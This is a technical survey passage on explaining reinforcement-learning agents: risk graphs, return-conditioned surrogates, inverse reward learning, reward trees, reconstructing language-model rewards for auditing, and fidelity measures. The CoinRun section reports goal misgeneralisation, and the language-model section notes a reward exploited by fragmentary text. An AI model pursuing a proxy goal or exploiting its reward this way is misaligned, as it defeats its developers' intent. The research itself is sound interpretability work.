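The average return says little about rare disasters. Davoodi and Komeili (2021), in *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models*, use a log to find out which states lead to disaster and which features make it more likely. Their method has four steps:

1. Group states that lie within a chosen distance of each other into nodes, and draw an arrow from one node to another wherever the log contains such a move.
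2. Mark every node that contains a fatal state, such as a crash, as risky. Then mark any node whose arrows all lead to risky nodes, and repeat until nothing changes.
3. Starting from the agent's current state, collect all the nodes within a few moves.
4. Fit a linear model that separates the risky nodes from the safe ones. Its weights show which changes in the features would increase the risk.

Suppose node A has arrows to B and C, where B leads only to a crash and C leads to the goal. B is risky because every logged path from it ends in a crash. A isn't risky, since the agent can still reach the goal through C. Davoodi and Komeili call states like B supercritical. In a critical state, by contrast, the right action can still prevent a crash.

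For a simulated two-legged robot, about 600,000 logged steps gave 150,000 nodes, about 900 of them risky. According to the linear model, moving the front leg further and faster in one state would increase the risk, which makes sense because the robot would fall forward. In a run of the lunar lander, the direction of risk reversed when the craft tilted the other way.

A small grid world shows why the arrows matter. The agent starts near a wall with deadly lava on the other side. The wall blocks the move to the right, and the graph contained no risky state within ten moves of the start. LIME, a general method that varies the inputs and fits a linear model to the results, still indicated that moving right was dangerous.

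The results depend heavily on the log. A state has "no way out" if the log doesn't contain one, so a state from which the agent crashed once may look hopeless even if another action would have avoided the crash. Davoodi and Komeili warn that this happens when the grouping distance is too small, and their robot graph may have this problem because it had only about four steps per node. If the distance is too large, a node can contain both safe states and states with no way out, yet look safe.

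The logs in the robot and lander experiments came from agents still in training, which crash often. A fully trained agent's log may contain no crashes, and the graph would then show no risk. The graph also describes the environment more than the agent, since a graph built from one agent's log can explain the risks that another faces.

Davoodi and Komeili also applied the method to records of intensive-care patients, with the doctors as the agent. They saw differences between patients who died and those who recovered, but they do not claim success because they had no robust way to check the explanations.

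### Asking for a higher return

A surrogate can also take the return as an input rather than predict it. Koirala and Fleming train trees to predict the action from the state, the time step and the return-to-go, which is the undiscounted sum of the rewards still to come. For the rewards 0, 0 and 1, the return-to-go is 1 at all three steps. It is known for every row of the log. When the surrogate acts, the user sets a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives.

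The result may look like a description of the agent with one extra feature, but the extra feature changes what it describes. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the exact policy that such a model would learn from unlimited data. If $\pi^*$ is the original agent's policy and $g$ is the return, it is

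$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi^*(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

The model starts with the agent's action probabilities and raises them for actions that were more often followed by a return of $g$.

Suppose an agent goes left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. Going left gives a return of 10 in 10% of cases, going right does so in 90%, and otherwise the return is 0. The agent goes left and gets a return of 10 in 8% of all cases, and goes right and gets a return of 10 in 18%. A surrogate with a target return of 10 therefore goes right with probability $18/26 \approx 69\%$, although the agent goes right only 20% of the time.

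With a target of 0, the surrogate goes left 97% of the time, which isn't the agent's policy either. To recover the agent's 80%, the analyst has to average the surrogate's answers for the two targets, weighting each by how often that return occurred, 26% and 74%. With a fixed high target, the surrogate shows how the agent acted in its more successful episodes.

If the agent always takes the same action in a state, the formula gives that action for every return in the log. The formula is undefined for higher returns, since $P(g \mid s)$ is 0, but a decision tree still returns an action. If the highest return in the log is 60, targets of 61 and 1,000 pass the same tests and end in the same leaf, so the tree returns an action that it learned from lower returns.

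High returns can also come from luck. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action always earns slightly less than 1, while a second rarely earns 1 and otherwise earns nothing. With a target of 1, the surrogate always chooses the second action, because only that action has ever earned exactly 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy if the environment has no chance events after the start, the target is the best achievable return and the log contains episodes that reach it. Such episodes can be extremely rare. For example, if success takes 20 correct choices in a row and the agent makes each one correctly half the time, only about one episode in a million succeeds.

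Koirala and Fleming's results show how far these policies can move away from the log. They compared plain cloning with return-conditioned trees, and with trees that give more weight to rows with high returns. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the scores were as follows, where 100 is expert level:

| Log | Plain cloning | Return-weighted | Return-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mediocre agent | 49 | 55 | 62 |
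| A mediocre agent and an expert, mixed | 53 | 111 | 111 |

The large gain came from the mixed log, where the new methods could favour the expert's rows. If a log combines two versions of an agent without the analyst knowing, the surrogate could describe only the better one. The weighted trees have a setting that controls how much high returns count, and at 0 they become ordinary behavioural clones. Neither kind is easy to read, since the weighted version usually had 100 trees up to 11 levels deep and the conditioned version had 1,000 trees up to 6 levels deep.

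A high target return does not guarantee a high actual return either. Koirala and Fleming (2024), in *F1tenth Autonomous Racing With Offline Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trained return-conditioned trees on 100 episodes from a hand-written controller that could drive a simulated car round a full lap. The controller followed a map, but the trees received only distance readings and the car's speed for the current step and the two before it. When the trees drove the same track, the car got stuck at a difficult right turn about a third of the way round. With 3,000 trees and a history of 50 observations, the car completed up to 90% of the lap on average, but it drove worse on other tracks.

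## Inferring what the agent is trying to achieve

A return predictor estimates how much reward an agent will earn, but it doesn't show which goal would explain the agent's actions. That goal may not match the logged rewards.

### Three things called "the reward"

The logged reward is the reward value recorded in each row of the log. The training reward, which the learning algorithm used to adjust the agent, can be different. For example, developers often reduce the points in Atari games to −1, 0 or 1 for training, while the log may contain the game's own score. An inferred objective is a reward function that would make the agent's behaviour sensible. It is the analyst's hypothesis, and the agent need not contain anything that corresponds to it.

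Suppose the developers of the corridor robot gave it an extra point for every step to the right during training, but the log contains only the points for leaving. Supervised regression on this log recovers the 10 points for the right-hand exit. It can't recover the unrecorded bonus or the 2 points for the left-hand exit, which the robot never used. It also can't show whether "leave by the exit worth more points" or "go right" better describes what the robot does.

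### From actions to objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the agent's actions and searches for a reward function under which they would be good choices. If the analyst assumes that the agent always takes the best action, the reward function has to satisfy

$$Q^{\pi}(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q^{\pi}(s, a)$$

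for every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$. Action-values depend on the discount factor and on what happens after each action, so the analyst has to know or estimate these too.

Inferring an agent's objective is attractive because the objective may still apply where a copied policy fails. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, contrast this approach with behavioural cloning and note that researchers regard a reward function as the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task.

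In the corridor, the left-hand exit is worth $x$ points and the right-hand exit $y$, both positive and unknown, and other steps earn nothing. Both robots go right from cell 2, which implies only that $y$ is at least as large as $x$. A query about cell 1 narrows this down. The first robot goes right there, so with its discount factor of 0.9, $x$ is at most $0.81y$. The second robot goes left, so with its discount factor of 0.4, $x$ is at least $0.16y$. If the right-hand exit is worth 10 points, the first robot's choices imply that the left-hand exit is worth at most 8.1, and the second's imply that it is worth between 1.6 and 10. The true value of 2 lies in both ranges.

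A wrong discount factor would spoil the second estimate. An analyst who assumed 0.9 for both robots would conclude from the second robot's choices that the left-hand exit is worth between 8.1 and 10 points. The analyst would think the two exits are worth nearly the same, when in fact the robot goes left because it discounts distant rewards heavily.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even a complete policy leaves many objectives possible. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it fits any agent. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged. Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change with the same property. It takes any function $F$ that gives each state a number, and replaces each reward $r$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ with

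$$r' = r + \gamma F(s') - F(s)$$

Take an environment with two states, A and B, where the agent can stay or move to the other state. Staying in A earns 1 point, staying in B earns 3 and moving earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, the best policy is to move to B and stay there. Now let $F(A) = 6$ and $F(B) = -2$. The reward for moving from A to B becomes $0 + 0.5 \times (-2) - 6 = -7$. The others change as follows, with action-values for an agent that acts in the best way afterwards:

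| State and action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original action-value | Shaped action-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1 | −2 | 2.5 | −3.5 |
| A, move to B | 0 | −7 | 3 | −3 |
| B, stay | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| B, move to A | 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Shaping changes all four rewards but not the best action in either state, because it lowers both action-values in A by 6 and raises both in B by 2. Staying in B is still better than leaving, since every reward in A is negative. Someone who read only the shaped rewards might think the agent should leave B, because moving now earns a higher immediate reward than staying.

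This works for any $F$. Along a path, the formula adds each later state's $F$ on arrival and subtracts it on the next step, with the same discount, so these terms cancel. Only $-F$ of the starting state is left, which is the same for every path from that state. If episodes end, $F$ has to be zero in the final state. Developers sometimes use shaping to speed up learning, which is another reason the training reward may differ from the logged one.

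### What unlimited data would reveal

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain possible when the analyst has unlimited data. If the agent is optimal, the analyst can assign any value to each state, and a reward function fits as long as the agent's actions achieve exactly these values and all other actions fall short. For example, a reward of 0 for whatever the agent does and −1 for anything else fits every deterministic agent without explaining its behaviour.

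Logged behaviour constrains the reward even less than the full policy would. In states that an optimal agent could reach but never visits, the reward can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make going there worthwhile.

Action probabilities contain more information. If the agent chooses better actions more often, according to a known formula, we can use the probabilities to calculate how much better those actions are. But the probabilities don't rule out shaping, and they reveal only the average reward over the states that an action may lead to. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, the agent behaves the same way whether the rewards are 5 and 5 or 1,000 and −990, because both pairs average 5.

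The difference matters when the environment changes. If the first state becomes 80% likely, the average is still 5 for the first pair of rewards but rises to 602 for the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function that fitted the old environment perfectly may imply any average reward in the new one, wherever the transition probabilities change. This result depends on allowing the reward to vary with the next state. An objective inferred in a simulator may therefore be a poor guide to the same robot in a real building.

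The ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in the same environment. But someone who wants to understand an agent usually also wants to know what it would do in other environments, where the remaining candidates can imply different behavior.

Observing the agent in additional environments can eliminate some candidate reward functions. In the two-state example, suppose that moving from A now fails one time in four and leaves the agent in A. Moving is still the best choice under the original rewards. If each shaped reward is a fixed amount for choosing an action, staying is now better under the shaped rewards, with a value of −4 compared with −4.57 for always trying to move. The agent's choice would then show which set of rewards is wrong. But if the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches,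 both sets of rewards have the same best policies in every environment with the same discount factor. Extra environments therefore help most when the analyst has good reason to assume a simple form of reward.

Knowing the environment's rules also helps. If a robot goes left because the way right is blocked, an analyst who doesn't know the rules could conclude that it values the left-hand exit.

### Agents that may be irrational

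So far the analyst has known how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an agent whose rationality is unknown. They treat its policy as the result of a reward function and a planning algorithm, and show that the policy doesn't uniquely determine the pair. A robot that goes right in a corridor may be taking the best action, if the right-hand exit is worth 10 points and the left-hand exit 2, or the worst action, if the right-hand exit is worth −10 and the left-hand exit −2. Both explanations predict the same action in every state of every environment, so the analyst can't distinguish them by observing the agent in more environments.

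Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. In the example, replacing "best" with "worst" and changing the signs barely lengthens the description. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about their paper, points out that if two theories make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to add assumptions about what counts as rational, which can't come from observation alone.

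Such assumptions have some support when the agent has been trained, because its developers used an algorithm designed to increase a reward. The agent is therefore unlikely to be choosing the worst actions on purpose. But training is rarely perfect, so the analyst still has to decide which actions are mistakes.

A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, so mistakes that lose more points are rarer. The robot steps back from cell 3 one time in five and loses 1.9 points by doing so, which gives a $\beta$ of about 0.73. With the same $\beta$, it should go left from cell 2 about 22% of the time, because that loses only 1.71 points. If it never does so, an analyst who keeps the assumption has to change the rewards to fit, perhaps by adding a reward for stepping back from cell 3. A mistake left over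 from training would then appear in the results as a goal. Repeating the analysis with a different model of mistakes would show whether the supposed goal depends on the assumption.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its developers meant to teach it.

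A log of the training levels fits both "reach the coin" and "go right". The logged rewards don't distinguish the two objectives, because the agent gets the coin at the moment it reaches the end of the level. Inverse reinforcement learning could return either objective, depending on which features the analyst supplied and which reward functions the method is biased towards.

Adding more training levels would leave the two explanations equally likely. To distinguish them, the analyst needs levels where the coin lies off the route to the end, so that fetching it requires a detour. If an agent that seeks coins would miss such a coin in 10% of levels and an agent that goes right would miss it in 90%, a single miss makes "go right" nine times as likely as "reach the coin", and two independent misses make it 81 times as likely.

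The analyst also has to check that the agent can make the detour, since a failed jump would look like indifference to the coin. Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent is trying to go right or to reach the end of the level. Testing that would require levels that end on the left. If the analyst can query the agent but can't run the game, showing it edited images with the coin behind the agent could provide similar evidence.

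### Readable rewards from preferences

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced a readable model of the objective called a reward tree, which is a decision tree with a reward in each leaf. The tree is learned from preference labels, which an agent's log doesn't contain. A judge provides them by comparing pairs of recorded runs and marking the better run in each pair. The tree therefore models what the judge wants, and it describes an agent's training reward only if developers then train the agent on it, as in these experiments.

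Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, build the tree as follows:

1. Give each run $i$ a score $g_i$, so that runs the judge preferred tend to score higher. The model assumes that the judge prefers run $j$ to run $i$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{g_i - g_j})$.
2. Start with a single leaf, and keep adding the split that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences.
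3. Prune the tree, with a small penalty for each leaf that remains.

To compute the rewards, the program divides each run's score evenly among its steps. A leaf's reward is the average share of all the steps that fall into it:

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,(g_i / T_i)}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of steps in run $i$, and $n_{il}$ is the number of those steps in leaf $l$. For example, suppose a good flight of 20 steps has a score of 20, or 1 per step, and a bad flight has a score of 0. A leaf with 4 steps from the good flight and 12 from the bad one gets a reward of $4/16 = 0.25$.

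Dividing the score evenly gives a good flight's worst moments as much credit as its best. In one tree, a leaf containing a single step from the eighth-best of 200 flights received a high reward, although the aircraft was then far from its target.

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) tested reward trees in a fast-jet simulator. The agent had to follow another jet in formation, chase one that turned at random, and approach a runway. The program described each step with 30 features. After every flight, a judge compared it with earlier flights, the program rebuilt the tree, and the agent flew again with the new rewards. Each experiment used 1,000 preference labels on 200 flights.

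The judge was a formula instead of a pilot, so the experimenters knew the true objective. They measured how much worse an agent flew with the learned rewards than with the formula itself. On this scale, 0 means no loss and 1 means that the agent did no better than random actions. The median results over ten repeats were:

| Reward model | Follow | Chase | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
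| Tree, splits chosen to predict preferences | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Tree, splits chosen to reduce variance | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The trees had about 20 leaves, and using these readable objectives reduced performance fairly little. About 20% of the labels could be wrong before performance fell significantly. On Follow and Land, the trees of the better type predicted the judge's preferences more accurately than the networks, but the trees' agents flew worse, so agreement with the labels is an imperfect measure of how good an objective is.

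For the chase task, Bewley and colleagues examined a tree with 17 leaves in detail. The formula heavily penalised flying below an altitude of 50, and the tree had learned this threshold. The agent flew below it in only 8 of 500 flights. But the formula also favoured a distance of 20 from the other jet, and the lowest distance in any of the tree's rules was 43.3, so a reader would not discover the ideal distance from the tree. The tree also used features that the formula didn't contain. The experimenters could identify these errors because they had written the formula. If a real pilot were the judge, they would have nothing to compare the tree with.

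*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) needs recorded behaviour but no preference labels. A language model writes reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search improves them until they fit an expert's recorded runs. People can read and test the code, but other objectives may also fit the same runs.

When the inferred objective is a neural network, it needs its own explanation. Wehner and colleagues inferred one from 1,000 runs in a grid world where the player rescues people from a fire. They explained it with pairs of short action sequences that start in the same state, with the reward for each. A second network trained on these pairs became better at predicting the rewards of new sequences, though not perfect.

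### Reconstructing a language model's reward

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a separate network that scores its responses. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the simplest description, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. There are no later states, so shaping can only add the same constant to every response to a given prompt.

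If training finds the best policy for such a reward $R$, the trained model $\pi_E$ and the original model $\pi_0$ are related by

$$\pi_E(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from 10% to 20% and lowers that of another from 10% to 5%. The ratio between them has gone from 1 to 4, so their rewards differ by $\beta \ln 4$, or about $1.4\beta$.

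Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR^3*, use this relation without needing the probabilities. They train a network to score one response from the trained model above four from the original model. The network's scores are the reconstructed reward. To test the method, they trained language models with five known reward models. Each reward model and its reconstruction ranked pairs of responses the same way in 84% to 88% of cases.

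They also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 compared the new models' responses with those of models trained on the true rewards, and preferred the new ones in 46% to 49% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. But a method that copied the trained model's behaviour without any explicit reward did slightly better. Successful retraining therefore shows only that the reconstructed reward leads to similar behaviour, and other rewards might do the same. The direct comparison with the known rewards is stronger evidence that the reconstruction is accurate.

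Two earlier projects concentrated on toxic language. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models to avoid it and inferred a reward that is linear in the model's internal features. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, also used a linear reward, but estimated a whole distribution of possible weights instead of a single set. They tested helpfulness as well. The three projects' accuracy figures measure different things:

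| Work | Language models | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | sorting sentences into toxic and non-toxic | 84% and 89% |
| Bou and colleagues | Llama, 1 and 8 billion parameters | scoring the trained model's response above the original's | 75% and 77% for toxicity, 73% for helpfulness |
| Beigi and colleagues | mainly Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | ranking two responses as the true reward does | 84–88% |

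In the first project, the inferred rewards were slightly better at detecting toxic sentences than the reward model used in training. They are therefore good toxicity detectors, but a faithful reconstruction would also have reproduced the training reward's mistakes. The training examples were already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so the method didn't have to discover that the reward depended on toxicity. Joselowitz and colleagues also saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of them performed similarly well but assigned quite different rewards, with some mainly penalising toxic sentences and others mainly rewarding harmless ones.

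Accuracy in the second project can't reach 100%, because the trained model's response won't always be the less toxic of the two. Bou and colleagues supplied the data in five rounds. A model trained on the reward from the first round avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

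The distribution of weights became much narrower over the five rounds than in a single-round run, although accuracy was about the same (75% and 76%). Bou and colleagues interpret this as reduced ambiguity. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive together or in parts, so if both runs used the same data, the extra narrowing comes from their approximation of it, not from evidence. Their uncertainty estimates still helped flag unfamiliar inputs, because they rose steadily with distance from the training data.

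A reconstructed reward may also be hard to interpret. Beigi and colleagues split theirs into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes another network's internal activity using a few active features at a time. They looked for features that contributed unusually heavily to the scores of bad responses. In a model that had learned to write too much, they found 22 such features, which covered habits like repetition and unnecessary caveats. This step needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so it is of limited use for finding faults that nobody has anticipated.

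All three methods also compare the trained model with the version from before reward training. Users of a finished commercial model usually can't access that earlier version.

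## Measuring agreement with the original agent

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the original agent's on a specified set of states. The result can depend heavily on which states are used. In the lane example, the tree agreed with the original agent in 98% of the logged states but in only 33% of the states it reached when acting on its own.

### Agreement on actions

The simplest measure is the share of states in which the surrogate $\hat\pi$ and the agent $\pi^*$ choose the same action:

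$$F = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{s \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat\pi(s) = \pi^*(s)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of test states, and the bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If $D$ comes from logged episodes held out of training, the analyst can compute $F$ from the log alone. The result then reflects the agent's usual behaviour and does not measure agreement in states that the agent avoids.

If $D$ contains the states that the surrogate reaches when it acts, the analyst also needs an environment and the actions the agent would take in those states. This version detects a surrogate that drifts off course, but it can also overstate agreement. For example, a surrogate that drives into a wall and keeps pressing "forward" may match an agent that would press "forward" there too, and thousands of identical states will then count as agreement. Reporting both versions is safest.

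For a stochastic agent, comparing only the most probable actions loses information. The total variation distance compares all the probabilities:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \big|\pi^*(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s)\big|$$

The total variation distance between the agent's and the surrogate's action probabilities is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two policies have no action in common. Suppose the agent brakes with probability 0.6 and accelerates with probability 0.4. A surrogate that brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1 has the same most likely action, but its distance from the agent is 0.3. If the surrogate's probabilities are instead 0.49 and 0.51, its most likely action differs from the agent's, but the distance is only 0.11. For continuous actions, the usual measures are the mean squared error and $R^2$, which is 1 minus the mean squared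 error divided by the variance of the agent's actions.

All these measures ignore what a mistake costs. A weighted version corrects this:

$$F_w = \frac{\sum_{s \in D} w(s)\, \mathbb{1}\big[\hat\pi(s) = \pi^*(s)\big]}{\sum_{s \in D} w(s)}$$

VIPER's weights, which measure the loss from the worst action, are one choice for $w$. In the corridor they were 6.1, 1.71 and 1.9 for cells 1 to 3. A surrogate that is wrong only in cell 1 has a plain agreement of 67% and a weighted agreement of 37%. The weights come from the agent's own value estimates, so a danger missing from those estimates gets too little weight. Harmless habits also get little weight, though they still belong in a description of the agent.

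### Comparing whole episodes

Small differences in action can add up or cancel out, so another approach is to start the surrogate and the agent from the same state and compare their trajectories. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) replaces a recorded human driver with a learned policy and measures how much the two cars typically differ in position, speed and lane offset. It also compares how often each collides, brakes hard or leaves the road.

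The distances are sensitive to timing. A car that follows the right route at 30 metres per second, but one second late, is 30 metres off at every step. In an environment with chance events, even two runs of the same agent diverge, so the surrogate's distance from the agent should be compared with the distance between the agent's own repeated runs. Event rates aren't sensitive to timing in this way, but they can match even if the events happen in different places.

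Policies that act differently can have the same return, so a return gap of zero is weak evidence that a surrogate acts like the original agent. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that earned the maximum score in a simplified game of Pong, as the original network did. A program that searches for proofs and counterexamples then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position, and random test games had not revealed the difference.

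### Errors of reward and return predictors

For surrogates that predict rewards or returns, the standard measure is the average squared difference between predicted and actual values, but it is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a game that awards one point every 1,000 steps, a model that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of only 0.001, yet its $R^2$ is slightly below zero, which means it does no better than predicting the average reward.

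Returns also vary by chance. If half the episodes from a state end with a return of 0 and half with 10, a model given only the state can do no better than predict 5, which has a squared error of 25.

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. Suppose three states have returns of 4, 5 and 10. A model that predicts 5, 4 and 10 has a mean squared error of 0.67 but ranks only two of the three pairs correctly. A model that predicts 14, 15 and 20 has a mean squared error of 100 but ranks all three correctly. Squared error is the better measure when the goal is to predict how much reward to expect, and ranking accuracy is better when the goal is to compare options. To test whether a model correctly ranks the actions within one state, the analyst needs the agent's action-values or an environment, because each row of the log shows the result of only one action.

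A surrogate that copies the agent's value network has one error against the network and another against the logged returns. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks trained on ordinary regression tasks. Some surrogates had a high $R^2$ against the network but predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A surrogate can therefore reproduce most of the variation in a network's predictions but miss the part that made the network useful.

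### Close copies that perform badly

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well agreement on recorded data predicts driving performance. They trained 45 neural networks to copy the steering of a scripted driver in a simulated town. The script had access to the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, while the networks received camera images, the car's speed and a simple command such as "left" or "straight". At several stages of each network's training, the researchers measured its steering error on recorded drives and the share of trips it completed when driving by itself.

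Among the half of the models with the lowest squared error, the correlation between error and success had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Leaving out the worst models usually weakens a correlation, but an analyst choosing among several decent surrogates is also comparing only the better models.

Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips. The network that crashed made a large, brief error in a turn, which barely affected its average.

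Changing the test states helped most. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included drives with random disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 when they included images from two side cameras, which show the road as it looks from a car pointing off course. Changing the measure also helped. Absolute error, which is less dominated by large mistakes, had a correlation of 0.61, and checking only whether the network steered left, right or straight had 0.65. Weighting errors by speed, a rough proxy for how serious they are, did not improve the correlation further.

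*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence for this, using published results for driving systems tested both on recordings and in a simulator. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned and recorded paths had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score, where −1 would be ideal. A score based on whether the planned path led to collisions, left the road or lacked progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. The samples are very small and the two sets of systems differ, but the difference in correlation is large.

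### SILVER and the two Atari games

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, found cases of both kinds: a close copy that played badly and a poor copy that played well. SILVER is a method that trains a surrogate on states near the boundary between two actions. The extended version works as follows:

1. For each logged state, calculate how much each feature contributed to the agent's choice. These contributions are called Shapley values.
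2. Sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions, so that states in the same cluster have similar contributions.
3. For every pair of clusters, find the state that lies most evenly between them.
4. Ask the agent for its action in each of these states, and fit a tree or a regression to the answers.

MsPacman has 9 actions, which form 36 pairs, and RoadRunner has 18 actions, which form 153 pairs. The surrogates learned MsPacman from 36 examples and RoadRunner from 153, although the agents had played 1,000 episodes.

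On MsPacman, a logistic regression chose the same action as the agent in 82.9% of states but played much worse. On RoadRunner, a decision tree matched a different agent in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than that agent.

Mistakes concentrated at junctions would explain the MsPacman result. The player spends much of the game in corridors, where the only choices are to go on or turn back, and makes the important decisions at junctions. If 80% of the states were in corridors and the surrogate always matched the original agent there, it could choose wrongly in 85% of the junction states and still have an overall agreement of 83%. This is a guess, because Qian and Zhao's results don't show where the mistakes fell.

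A surrogate can do well despite low agreement with the agent. RoadRunner's 18 actions are combinations of joystick and button inputs, and if two of them move the character in the same way, choosing one over the other counts as a disagreement but doesn't affect the game. Two actions can also lead to different positions with almost the same value. The agent also makes mistakes, and a simple rule may avoid them. The tree's lead was small, so it may be partly due to chance.

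*ReShap*, which fits its surrogates to all the logged states, found a larger difference on the lunar lander. A tree matched the agent in 78% of states and obtained 46% of the agent's return, while a logistic regression matched it in 73% and obtained 198%.

The gap between a surrogate's average return and the agent's sets a minimum for how often the two act differently. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100, the agent averages 60 and the surrogate averages 80. Given the same chance events, the two would earn the same return in any episode where they chose the same actions. The 20-point gap must therefore come from episodes in which they acted differently. Their returns in any one episode can differ by at most 100 points, so they must act differently in at least 20% of episodes. The same minimum applies to a surrogate that averages 40. When the goal is to describe the agent, a gap in either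 direction is an error, and analysts should report its size without treating a higher score as a success.

### FIPE: adding resemblance to the objective

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that existing methods for extracting readable policies pursue reward at the expense of resemblance. In one scenario of the strategy game StarCraft II, they report, VIPER's surrogate explained only about 40% of the agent's decisions. Their own method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for differing from the agent:

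$$R_t = U_t - \eta\,\big(\pi^*(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s)\big)^2$$

$U_t$ is the return from step $t$ onward, and $\eta$ sets how much resemblance counts. The agent and the surrogate share control while the program collects data, as in DAgger. The program then trains a new surrogate and keeps it if its total, including the penalty, is higher than the old one's. The program holds up to ten candidates and ranks them by their results in short test games.

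Liu, Chen and Tan tested FIPE on battles between two teams of three units and two teams of eight. They also replaced the tree with two other models. A nearest-neighbour model copies the agent's actions in the most similar recorded states, and a support vector machine (SVM) separates the actions with boundaries that can be curved. The table gives each surrogate's agreement with the agent and the share of battles it won:

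| Method and surrogate | Three units: agreement | Three units: wins | Eight units: agreement | Eight units: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbour | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, SVM | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

With three units, FIPE's tree matched the agent far more often than the other trees and won more battles. With eight, its advantage in agreement shrank to about two percentage points. Agreement and performance were also less closely related with eight units than in the Atari games. VIPER's tree and FIPE's SVM had almost the same agreement, but the tree won less than 1% of its battles and the SVM won 79%. FIPE's tree had the highest agreement but won only 24%.

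The evidence that earlier methods trade resemblance to the agent for reward is mixed. With three units, VIPER matched the agent less often than DAgger and won about as many battles, so its weighting reduced resemblance without a clear benefit. With eight units, it matched the agent about as often as DAgger but won far fewer battles, whereas a method that traded resemblance for reward should have won more. Liu, Chen and Tan suggest that VIPER's sampling discards too many useful examples in complex battles.

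That criticism doesn't apply to ordinary DAgger, which counts disagreements and ignores reward. Deproost and colleagues describe the field in nearly the opposite way, writing that most distillation methods only minimise the difference in behaviour and leave out the value of actions. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* uses a training objective that adds the loss of advantage to the distance between the two policies.

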